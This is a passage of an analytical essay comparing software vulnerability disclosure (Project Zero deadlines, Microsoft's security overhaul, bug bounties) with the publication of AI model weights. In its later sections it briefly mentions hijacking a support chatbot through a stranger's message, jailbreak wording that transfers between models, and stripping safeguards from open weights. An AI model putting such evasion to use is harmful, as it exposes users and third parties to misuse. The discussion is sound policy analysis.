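Schoen warned that the samples were small and that his colleagues' choice of targets could affect average fix times as much as vendors' behaviour did. His data support the warning. The largest improvement was in a mixed group of vendors and projects that each received fewer reports, from Samsung and Oracle to small open-source projects. Their average fell from 63 days in 2019 to 29 in 2021, but the 2021 figure covers only 14 flaws. The combined average for Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux fell from 68 days to 59. Google's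 own average fell from 49 days to 22 and then rose to 53.

For open-source browsers, Schoen could also separate the time spent writing a fix from the time spent delivering it. On average, a fix appeared in the public code about 9 days after the report, but users waited another 37 days for a version that contained it. This wait was 61 days for WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, and 25 for Google's Chrome. Pressure to write fixes faster could therefore save only a few days, while more frequent releases could save weeks. While users waited, attackers could work out the flaw from the fix in the public code.

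Vendors can fix a flaw quickly but badly. Hurley (2022) reported that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays people for finding flaws, had shortened its deadlines in response to incomplete and ineffective patches. One of its members blamed companies for skipping careful review to move quickly. If a study measures only the average number of days to a patch, an incomplete patch counts the same as a complete one.

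### The early-notice trial

In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each flaw it found within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. Tim Willis of Project Zero explained that the notice would name the vendor and the product and give the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. A company that makes a chip or shared software may have a fix ready long before phone makers and others build it into their own products. Project Zero aimed to shorten that delay by letting phone makers and others know early to expect a fix.

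Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the trial, despite his long support for publication.

Project Zero posted the report date and fix time of each flaw, so Schoen's figures can be extended. The averages below include only flaws that vendors had fixed.

| Flaws reported in | Number fixed | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 199 | 67 |
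| 2020 | 87 | 54 |
| 2021 | 63 | 52 |
| June to December 2025 | 37 | 81 |
| January to early November 2026 | 57 | 48 |

In late 2025, the average was back to about where it had been at the start of the improvement Schoen measured. Project Zero's 2025 records include three flaws in BigWave, a video component in Google's own Pixel phones, that each took about 200 days to fix. Without them, the average would have been 70 days, still well above the 2021 average.

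The 2026 average of 48 days looks much better but leaves out the slowest cases. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed 44 unfixed flaws still within the deadline and six past it. Five of those six were in Google's Android or Pixel products. Counting the six at their age on that date would raise the average to 61 days, and it will rise further when vendors fix them. The mix of products also differs between the two years. The 2026 figures include four flaws in FreeType, a free program for displaying fonts, whose developers fixed each one within four days.

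None of this shows whether early notice worked. The trial covered every flaw that Project Zero reported under its normal deadline, so there is no comparison group without early notice. The time to a fix is also the wrong measure, because the trial was meant to get finished fixes to users sooner. Project Zero tracks when protection first reached a user's device, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws fixed in 2026.

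### Reading a trend without a comparison group

Project Zero's record shows that large vendors can usually fix serious flaws within 90 days, which was in doubt when many fixes took over six months. It also makes it unlikely that deadlines caused vendors to give up. It can't show how much of the speed is because of the deadline.

The 90-day limit was already in force in 2019, so it doesn't by itself explain why fixes came faster in 2020. Vendors may have needed years to adapt to it, but they were also changing for other reasons. Schoen suspected that they had learned from one another and grown used to deadlines from many sources. He attributed Chrome's quick fixes partly to its frequent releases, and Microsoft's slower ones to its monthly update schedule.

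It would be useful to compare the flaws Project Zero reported with flaws of similar severity that other people reported to the same vendors without a deadline. Even then, vendors might be fixing Project Zero's flaws faster partly by delaying fixes for the others. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. Suppose a vendor fixes the flaws Project Zero reported 20 days sooner by moving engineers off an equal number of other flaws, which then take 20 days longer. The comparison would show a gap of 40 days, although the vendor's average had not changed. Schoen raised a related concern that vendors may act faster on his team's reports because the threat of publication is real and the reports are reliable.

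On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed. The period is 90 days for now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. She argued that the old timetable no longer protected users because AI helps attackers quickly find flaws and work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes.

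Under the previous rule, the team published the details 30 days after a fix, so if a vendor finished on day 90, users had until day 120 to install the patch. Now the details come out on day 90, which leaves those users no extra time. If a vendor finishes on day 47, its users get 13 more days than before, because the details would previously have come out on day 77.

Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change could leave users exposed to published flaws that had no patches. They also worried that short deadlines would lead companies to fix less severe flaws before worse ones, and that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich phased in the change partly for these reasons.

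The shorter deadlines will allow a better test than the 90-day rule did, because the dates of the changes are known in advance. If vendors fix flaws reported by Project Zero faster in February 2027, but not similar flaws reported by people who kept their old deadlines, the new rule will be a likely cause. If fixes for the other flaws slow down at the same time, vendors will have shifted effort to Project Zero's reports rather than increased it overall. Detecting either result would require vendors to publish dates for flaws that Project Zero did not report, which Schoen asked them to do in 2022.

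## Has exposure changed how software companies build and guard their products?

A company can release patches faster without making fewer mistakes in its next product. The best-documented case of a company going further is Microsoft, which between 2002 and 2004 reorganised how it wrote software. It did so after worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, had exploited flaws in its software on a huge scale and customers had begun to consider leaving. Reports of such flaws had not been enough to prompt the change.

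### From Code Red to the Gates memo

Christopher Budd, who joined Microsoft's security response team in April 2001, describes the earlier period in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012). His team belonged to the marketing organisation for Windows Server, and product groups often resisted fixing flaws that outsiders had reported. The team kept a list of the usual excuses, including that a flaw was "just a theoretical issue". Schneier, as an outsider, had also heard the word "theoretical" from companies.

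In June 2001 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in IIS, its web server software, that the security firm eEye had reported. Less than a month later the Code Red worm used that flaw to infect nearly half a million servers, according to Lemos in *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*. Microsoft had patched the flaw promptly, but many customers had not installed the patch. On 18 September a second worm, Nimda, began to spread, partly through known flaws in IIS (Ahmad, 2001, *Nimda Worm*).

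The consulting firm Gartner then advised companies hit by both worms to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS", as The Register (2001) reported. eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* notes that the firm rarely warned clients against specific software. One insurance underwriter was already charging IIS users up to 15% more, a decision that predated Code Red. Microsoft's spokesman called Gartner's advice extreme and said IIS was as secure as its competitors.

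Microsoft's internal response was less dismissive. Cherry (2001) reports in *Get Secure, Stay Secure* that within about two weeks of Nimda, the Windows division was reviewing its security tools and holding calls with key customers. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, recalls in the company's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the team behind .NET, its new platform for web services, paused development that autumn to train its engineers and look for flaws.

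On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. He told them to choose security when it conflicted with adding new features. Over the following year, Lemos reports, Microsoft halted much of its product development and trained nearly 8,500 developers in secure programming. Microsoft put the cost at about $100 million.

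### How much was due to flaws, attacks and customers

In the memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full, Gates referred to weekly reports of new flaws in all kinds of software and to the "highly publicized computer viruses" of the previous year. But he mainly argued that customers would not adopt .NET unless they trusted it.

A Microsoft spokesman denied that the memo responded to any particular incident (CRN, 2002, *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security*), but Budd and Howard both say the worms played a large part in the change. The spokesman had a reason to play down the worms, while Budd and Howard were recalling their own work ten and twenty years later. Howard also describes a small team that was already helping Windows developers write safer code in 2001, so the worms probably sped up and expanded an existing effort.

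The causes can't be weighed exactly, but the order of events suggests how they combined. Microsoft had received reports of flaws for years, and its product groups had resisted them. The worms exploited known flaws and caused losses that customers could see, and the customers' reaction made Gates care about those losses. In the economists' model of patch timing, the worms raised both L, the customers' losses, and λ, the share of those losses that the vendor bears. eWeek estimated the damage from Code Red alone at about $2 billion, most of which presumably fell on people other than Microsoft.

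Attacks continued after the memo. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. David Litchfield, who had found the flaw, estimated that fewer than one in ten users had installed the patch. Blaster followed in August and infected more than 25 million computers, by Microsoft's later count. Tim Rains, who worked on the company's response to both worms, told Lemos that Blaster "really galvanized the entire company". Two months after Blaster, Microsoft devoted its next major update of Windows XP to security.

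### The Security Development Lifecycle

In about 2004 Microsoft's senior leaders authorised a permanent set of rules, the Security Development Lifecycle (Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*). Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe what it requires at each stage:

- During design, developers list what an attacker might want and how the attacker could reach it, then plan defences. Microsoft's security team considered this step, called threat modelling, the most valuable.
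- While writing the code, they scan it with automated tools, feed it malformed input to see whether it fails, and review it by hand.
- Two to six months before the product is finished, a central security team that did not build it judges whether it is ready for customers.
- After release, the developers study each reported flaw for its cause and look for others like it.

The rules became mandatory for software that handles personal information, connects to a network or is meant for use in organisations. Engineers working on such software also had to take security training every year. These count as changes in practice because they applied to every new product, whether or not anyone had reported a flaw in it.

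The early results looked good. In its first 320 days on the market, Windows Server 2003 needed 9 security bulletins that Microsoft rated critical or important, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server. Critics questioned the comparison because Microsoft had changed its severity scale between the two products. The company replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that it had re-rated the older bulletins under the new scale.

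That answers one objection, but the count still depends on how hard outsiders searched each product and how Microsoft grouped flaws into bulletins. Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to conclude that the new process had made Microsoft's software more secure. They presented the falling counts as encouraging evidence from small samples.

### Does finding flaws leave software safer?

A vendor may work hard at removing flaws and still make little difference if enough of them remain. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper he presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005, asked whether the search was worth the effort. He compared two choices open to someone who finds a flaw. If the finder reports it, the vendor publishes it with a patch, and attackers exploit customers who are slow to install the patch. If the finder keeps quiet, criminals may find the flaw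 themselves and exploit it secretly before the public learns of it. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

p × (S + A) > A

Here p is the chance that criminals find the flaw independently, S is the harm from secret attacks, and A is the harm from attacks after publication. If A is 100 and S is 50, p must exceed two thirds. Rescorla reasoned that if a program contains a great many flaws, criminals are unlikely to find the same one.

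To judge how many flaws remain, he looked at whether people found fewer of them as a program aged. He took dates and affected versions from a US government index of flaws and examined four programs: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a clear decline. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. When he pooled 1,391 flaws in a way that favoured finding a decline, he estimated from the fitted curve that half the flaws would be found in about 2.8 years.

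Rescorla concluded that the data showed too little benefit from searching for vulnerabilities to justify the effort, not that searching was useless. He wrote that there was no good evidence that embarrassment pushes vendors to produce more secure software, and he left this effect, the one most relevant here, out of his calculation. His result therefore can't show that exposure fails to change vendors' practice.

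In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) suspected that the index often gave the wrong age for a flaw because it could omit older affected versions. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, and traced each flaw through the project's archive to the version that introduced it. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

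The decline was slow. It took at least 2.6 years for half the original flaws to be found, and about a third, or roughly 40, remained at the end of the study, according to estimates from the best-fitting model. Ozment and Schechter could not measure the number or skill of the people searching, so some of the decline may reflect waning interest. They also chose OpenBSD because its developers pay unusual attention to security, so it is a poor guide to the average vendor.

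The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Finding and fixing flaws can slowly make a stable body of code safer, but a vendor that keeps adding code also adds new flaws. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became safer with age, but the developers' new code was not necessarily more secure than their old code, so years of flaw reports had improved the products more clearly than the way developers wrote code.

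In 2026 AI found many flaws that earlier searches had missed. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that one release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic reports that the model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which must have survived most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. A fall in reports can therefore mean that people have found the flaws their tools can detect, while many others remain. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, believes that defenders can now find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. The same tools strengthen the case for fixing flaws under Rescorla's own formula, because criminals who use them are more likely to find the same flaw, which raises p.

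### Paying people who find flaws

Many companies now pay outsiders to report flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, trace the first known bounty to the browser company Netscape in 1995, but few companies copied it then. Businesses that bought flaws from their finders appeared in the following decade, and Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others set up their own bounties in the early 2010s. Ruohonen and Allodi see the motives of the full-disclosure movement behind these programmes, but the company usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, who must do so privately and let the company control when the details come out. A finder who accepts these terms gives up the threat of publication that Schneier thought made companies act.

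Microsoft paid out more than $40 million in bounties between 2011 and January 2022, or about $4 million a year. That is much less than the $100 million it spent in the first year of Trustworthy Computing, although the bounty total excludes the cost of staff who check reports and write patches. Companies that run their bounties through a platform also pay it a fee. HackerOne, the best-known platform, was taking a 20% cut of rewards in 2018.

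The return on a bounty is harder to establish. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) shows mathematically how a bounty can raise a vendor's profit by making an honest researcher more likely to find a severe flaw before a criminal does, but it does not measure what real programmes save. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a criminal who finds the flaw first would cost the vendor $1 million, and a $20,000 bounty lowers the chance of this from 30% to 25%. The vendor avoids an expected loss of $50,000 and pays at most $20,000, plus the cost of handling reports.

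In the same model, a vendor with a bounty releases its product earlier under some conditions because further testing is worth less to it. Gal-Or and colleagues regard bounties as an addition to careful development rather than a replacement for it. Ruohonen and Allodi raise the related worry that paying for reports of flaws could draw money away from preventing them. They also examined nearly 160,000 website flaws that volunteers had reported through a platform that paid no rewards. Site owners were slow to fix the flaws and seemed to learn little from earlier reports.

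### Laws that make companies reveal breaches

In 2003, US states began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been lost or stolen. Supporters expected the embarrassment and expense of disclosure to make companies guard data better. States adopted these laws in different years, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare changes in identity theft between states with a law and states that did not yet have one. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they used complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

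This design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison of one company, but the estimate is fragile. An earlier version of the study, with data up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Many victims never complain to the commission, and a notification law may prompt more of them to report, which would hide part of any benefit. Companies also hold data on people in many states, so one state's law may have protected residents of other states.

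Even a precise estimate would not show whether companies had improved their security or whether people who received a notice had watched their bank accounts more closely.

### The Windows source code leak

In February 2004, parts of the source code of Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 appeared on the internet. Traces in the files pointed to Mainsoft, a company that had licensed the code from Microsoft. Within days, someone used the code to find a flaw in how Internet Explorer 5 handled images, and published the flaw. Microsoft said it had already found the flaw and removed it from a newer version of the browser. US prosecutors later won a conviction against a man who had sold copies of the code.

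Nothing comparable to the Gates memo followed the leak. Microsoft's leaders authorised the Security Development Lifecycle at around the same time, but the company had been using its main steps since 2002, so the leak probably did not prompt it. The leak also caused far less visible harm than the worms, so customers had little reason to demand a change and Microsoft could treat it mainly as a police matter.

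### When exposure changed practice

Repeated attacks made a difference at Microsoft. Email viruses such as Melissa and LoveLetter had already embarrassed the company, but Lemos describes the changes that followed as piecemeal. Four major worms in just over two years were much harder to treat as isolated accidents.

A single severe event can be enough to change how software is maintained. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the internet used to encrypt traffic. Large technology companies that depended on the program began to fund its upkeep. By the end of 2016 its developers were making three times as many changes to the code each month as before, and they had found and fixed 91 flaws.

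It also helped that people knew to blame Microsoft, because each of the worms attacked its products and put the company in the news. Victims of identity theft, by contrast, can rarely tell which company lost their data, a problem that notification laws try to fix.

Blame put more pressure on software companies when customers could act on it. Gartner could recommend two rival web servers by name, and Gates worried about a new platform that customers had not yet adopted. Even then, the pressure had limits. No other insurer told eWeek it would treat IIS differently.

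Finally, Microsoft already knew how to make its code more secure. Howard and a colleague had spent 2001 writing a manual on secure programming, and Howard gave Gates a copy in December, a few weeks before the memo. The company was also developing tools to find security flaws in code. Gates only had to get thousands of developers to stop their other work and apply what the company knew.

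## How far does the software comparison apply to model weights?

A company can usually fix a flaw in its software, and its customers want the fix. The same is true of some faults in AI models, such as a chatbot that strangers can trick into revealing its owner's data. Deliberate misuse is different because the person who holds the weights does not want a safeguard and somebody else suffers the harm. Experience with software is therefore a fair guide to how developers treat faults that hurt their users, but a poor one to how publishing weights affects misuse.

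Even in software, faster patches are only half of the record, because publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as vendors.

### What attackers gain from disclosure

In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found that vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure, but that attacks also became more frequent for a time.

Three members of the group then studied attacks using honeypots, which are computers with no real users, set up to attract attackers (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*). They recorded the traffic reaching 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They checked it for attempts to exploit 328 flaws drawn at random from a public database, and found attempts on only 44 of them.

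The simplest comparison suggested that publishing a flaw increased attacks by 0.74 per computer per day and that patching a public flaw reduced them by 0.48. Both figures depend on an arithmetic error. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the paper's table lists the change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting that entry and a few smaller ones reduces the estimated effect of publication to about 0.27, too small to distinguish from zero, and almost eliminates the estimated effect of a patch.

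The paper's statistical models do not use that table. One follows each flaw over time and estimates that a published flaw attracts 0.11 more attacks a day than a secret one, and a patched flaw another 0.17. In another model, which also accounts for the age of the flaw and the patch, attacks jump at publication and then slowly decline, and they drop when the vendor patches a flaw that is already public. Publication increases attacks in both models, but the results for patches conflict. One reason may be that attackers learn from patches too. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication if a patch was available and 40 days after if it was not.

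Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They took malicious files known to exploit a particular flaw and checked whether those files had appeared on any of the computers before the flaw became public. They found 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

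The larger factors probably overstate the change. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the files for the period before disclosure, but detections by antivirus software for the period after, and that software improves once its makers know about a flaw. The 18 flaws were also unusual, because criminals knew about them before disclosure. Still, the pattern is plausible. While the flaws were secret, attacks using 15 of them had reached fewer than 1,000 machines per flaw, so disclosure may have spread the attacks from selected targets, which secrecy had not protected, to computers in general.

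In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used 2.4 billion alerts from the intrusion detection systems of 960 firms to compare software flaws made public immediately with flaws reported to the vendor first. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, so their total number was about the same. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), Ransbotham and Mitra interpret the earlier end as a sign that defenders also acted sooner, but they do not conclude that either method is better.

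Full disclosure sped up attacks most when people reported many flaws at once, perhaps because security staff were overstretched. This result is therefore relevant to AI tools that find flaws in bulk.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines what happened to the flaws these organisations disclosed. It compares 13 of the organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from its models, over the six months before and after the launch.

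Each firm with access had been disclosing about 29 flaws a month. Relative to the Chinese firms, their disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 more a month, and their disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws that an outside programme reported to them. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

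The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks if firms disclose more flaws. Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit two of them. If a better search tool raises the number disclosed to 220 and attackers exploit the same two, the share drops from 2% to 0.9%, although the tool has not prevented any attacks. Mosk found much the same pattern when he compared the firms with 26 large non-Chinese ones. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and he calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. His data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

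The comparison with Chinese firms has other weaknesses. The Chinese firms are mostly smaller and disclose flaws under stricter national rules. Evidence of attacks on their products typically appears 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the firms with access. Only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws counted as exploited within three months. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, disclosures by the firms with access rose by only about 40%, but that comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June.

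The dates of attacks are also uncertain. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* found that about two thirds of the exploitation dates in open records were the days a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the first attack. Mosk used one of the same catalogues.

Even if the results are accurate, they provide little evidence about the effects of releasing weights. Anthropic kept the weights and chose who could use the model, and attackers did not have it. This gave defenders a head start, as coordinated disclosure does. The results support the claim that capable models help defenders, but an open release would give attackers the same model on the same day. Mosk himself expects that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on the relative abilities of the two sides.

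### A flaw report and a working model

Attackers can learn from a flaw report where a program is weak, but they may still have to write the code that exploits it, whereas someone who downloads model weights has a finished tool. The closest software equivalent to releasing weights is publishing an attack program. One example is Mirai, which hijacked internet-connected devices in 2016. SecurityWeek reports that the release of its source code led to copycat versions.

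More tools do not always lead to more attacks. In Mosk's comparison with the 26 non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with public attack code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited stayed the same. Attackers may not have time to use all the code available. Weights also have many harmless uses, while attack code has few, so the case for publishing weights doesn't depend only on security.

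A software company can often send a patch to its users automatically. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that people can run an open-weight model offline and may never hear about an update. Those who do hear about it may be using a modified version. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several countries. Each company in the chain inherits the original model's faults and would have to install the update itself.

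Whether the person with the copy would want a correction depends on the fault.

| | Software flaw | Model fault that harms its user | Deliberate misuse of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A worm can enter a web server | A stranger's message can take control of a support chatbot | A fraudster uses an altered model to write scam emails |
| Who is harmed | Mostly whoever runs the software, and their customers | The company running the chatbot, and its customers | People who may never have used the model |
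| Does the holder want a fix? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the developer can do after release | Send out a patch | Publish a corrected model and urge people to switch | Very little about existing copies |

The two cases overlap a little. A server infected with Code Red attacked other people's servers, so an owner who installed the patch also protected strangers, though the owner had a reason of their own to install it. When honest users switch to a safer model, they don't protect the victims of a fraudster who keeps using the old one.

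Outsiders can also check less in a model than in a program. If a company publishes source code, anyone can rebuild the program and see whether it matches the version the company sells. *Can Open Be Too Open?* reports that researchers have managed a comparable check for models of about 1 billion parameters, but not for the most capable ones.

### The next version as a patch

A developer of open-weight models can partly make up for the lack of a patch by correcting a fault in its next model. This may work well for the company with the support chatbot. Switching to the new model takes more work than installing a software update, because the company has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, but it has a reason to switch.

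The fraudster might also want to switch to a much more capable model, but he can keep the old one for tasks the new one refuses.

Old models also become less dangerous in some areas as the world changes. An old model becomes less useful for finding software flaws as vendors fix the ones it can find. Its ability to write a convincing scam email lasts much longer, as would any knowledge of how to make a pathogen, and publishing a better model does little to reduce either danger.

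A developer can learn from its mistakes and become more careful with each release while its earlier releases continue to cause harm. In software, better practices usually do more to reduce the harm from earlier releases, because many customers install the fix.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against applying conclusions from software security to AI research in general, including code and weights. They were writing after the dispute over GPT-2. OpenAI had called its staged release of the model an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics used the same vocabulary.

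Grover's developers released the model, which was built to generate fake news, for reasons familiar from debates about publishing software flaws. They thought that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the threat and that secrecy would not work. Two master's students at Brown University built a copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, noted that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them, while OpenAI was delaying GPT-2's release for several months.

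Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments depend on facts about software that may not hold elsewhere. In their framework, publication reduces misuse only if it helps defenders more than attackers. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Access to model weights widens this group to include people who could not have afforded to train the model.

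The same two tests apply to defenders. Defenders also need people to work on a solution, an effective solution to exist, and that solution to reach everyone who needs it at a bearable cost.

Software flaws meet these standards well. Attackers can often find them independently, and a vendor can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, then distribute it over the internet. Locks meet the standards less well. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and people would have had to replace the locks by hand. Nuclear engineering meets the standards least well, because knowing how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker.

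Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse would resemble the locks, because AI imitates people and exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that habit. A program that detects artificial speech might help, but it could require monitoring calls, and attackers can train their models to evade it. The Grover researchers found that after their detector had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect.

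They also doubted that the most important defenders learn much from publication. A company like Facebook has its own AI researchers, who may well make the same discovery themselves. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

One reply is that the paper's argument depends on AI being used against social habits, while some of the main worries in 2026 concern hacking. Hackers target software, which vendors can patch, and models help vendors find what to patch. Hugging Face's staff also used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in when hosted models refused to help. This reply has some force for hacking but not for fraud. For biology, the paper gives a separate reason for caution, which is that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against.

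Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard whether someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. A developer can object that it doesn't set rules for the field, and that if a rival will release an equally capable model next month, withholding its own delays misuse by only a month. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they all publish. A decision that is reasonable for each developer can still leave everyone worse off, which is one reason some people want governments to decide.

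The paper deliberately considers only misuse, so a release that increases misuse could still be worthwhile for its benefits to science or the economy. It also sets aside whether publication makes developers more careful. Its point about solutions still applies to that question, because public pressure can make a developer look for a safeguard but cannot ensure that an effective one exists.

### Reporting flaws without publishing weights

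Reporting a fault in a hosted model is a closer parallel to software disclosure. The person who finds the fault can set a deadline, and the developer can correct the model for every user at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The developer also has paying customers who may leave. The evidence that deadlines speed up patches should therefore apply much better to these reports than to the release of weights.

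Many companies are not ready to receive reports of flaws in their AI products. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell such products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 17%, mostly companies that provide models, made clear which reports about AI they would accept. Another 44% had policies that did not mention AI. The remaining 39% includes the companies with no channel and those that rejected reports about AI.

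Companies clarified their rules only after academics had studied AI flaws and real incidents had occurred. This exposure may have prompted them, or they may have just needed time to write policies for a new product. The policies also tend to cover technical attacks, while most public incidents involve harmful content.

The comparison is imperfect even for hosted models. A software company can often remove a flaw completely, but a filter that blocks one harmful request may miss the same request in different words. Wording that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on another's model, so a private report to a single company can leave the others unprepared.

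Coordinated disclosure is much less useful for open-weight models. Suppose a researcher finds an easy way to remove a model's safeguards and gives the developer 90 days' notice before publishing it. The developer can use the time to improve its next model, but every existing copy will remain as vulnerable as before, however long the researcher waits. The researcher has to choose between publishing the method to inform future developers and withholding it from people who already have the weights.

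### What exposure does to the return on safeguards

A simple decision model shows how these differences could affect a developer's choices. Like the economists' model of patch timing, it assumes the developer weighs the cost of acting against its own share of the harm. The model and its numbers are only illustrative.

Let s be the developer's safeguard effort, from 0 to 1, measured as the share of potential harm that the safeguards would prevent if nobody tampered with them. The developer chooses s to minimise

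ks²/2 + λH(1 − rs)

The first term is the cost of the safeguards, which rises faster and faster as s grows, and k sets how expensive they are. H is the potential harm and λ, as before, is the share the developer bears. The new element is r, the share of the protection that survives tampering. A little more effort costs ks and saves the developer λHr, so it should stop where the two are equal:

s = λHr/k

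For a hosted model with λ = 0.2, H = 100 and k = 40, r = 1 because nobody outside the company can alter it, and the developer chooses s = 0.5. If it publishes the weights and only a fifth of the protection survives, r = 0.2 and its effort falls to 0.1. The developer cares as much about harm as before, but the same effort now prevents less of it.

Publication may also raise H, because more people can misuse the model, and λ, because the developer may attract more blame.

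| Case | λ | H | r | Effort s | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.2 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Published, weak safeguards | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 98 |
| Published, weak safeguards, more blame | 0.4 | 150 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 141 |
| Published, durable safeguards, more blame | 0.4 | 150 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 69 |
| Published, durable safeguards, less blame | 0.1 | 150 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 130 |

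People who expect exposure to make developers careful have something like the fourth case in mind. The developer puts in almost twice as much effort as it did for the hosted model, but the remaining harm still rises from 50 to 69. Evidence that a developer has become more careful therefore would not settle whether publication made people safer.

Sceptics expect r to be low. If r is 0.2, λH has to grow fivefold to keep effort the same. They can also argue that publication lowers λ, because the developer can blame whoever removed the safeguards. A developer that gives its model away also may not lose much when users leave, whereas Microsoft stood to lose paying customers. Researchers can measure r by tampering with models, but they can't measure λ that way because it depends on courts, customers and the press.

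The model also treats all safeguards alike. A developer that decides to publish its weights might stop spending on filters and spend more on its training data, and an observer who looked at only one of the two would misjudge how careful the developer is.

A possible leak has a smaller effect than a planned release. If a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that its private weights will leak, the expected share of protection that survives is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and its effort falls only from 0.5 to 0.46. It has a much stronger reason to guard the weights, since keeping them private preserves the value of its other safeguards.

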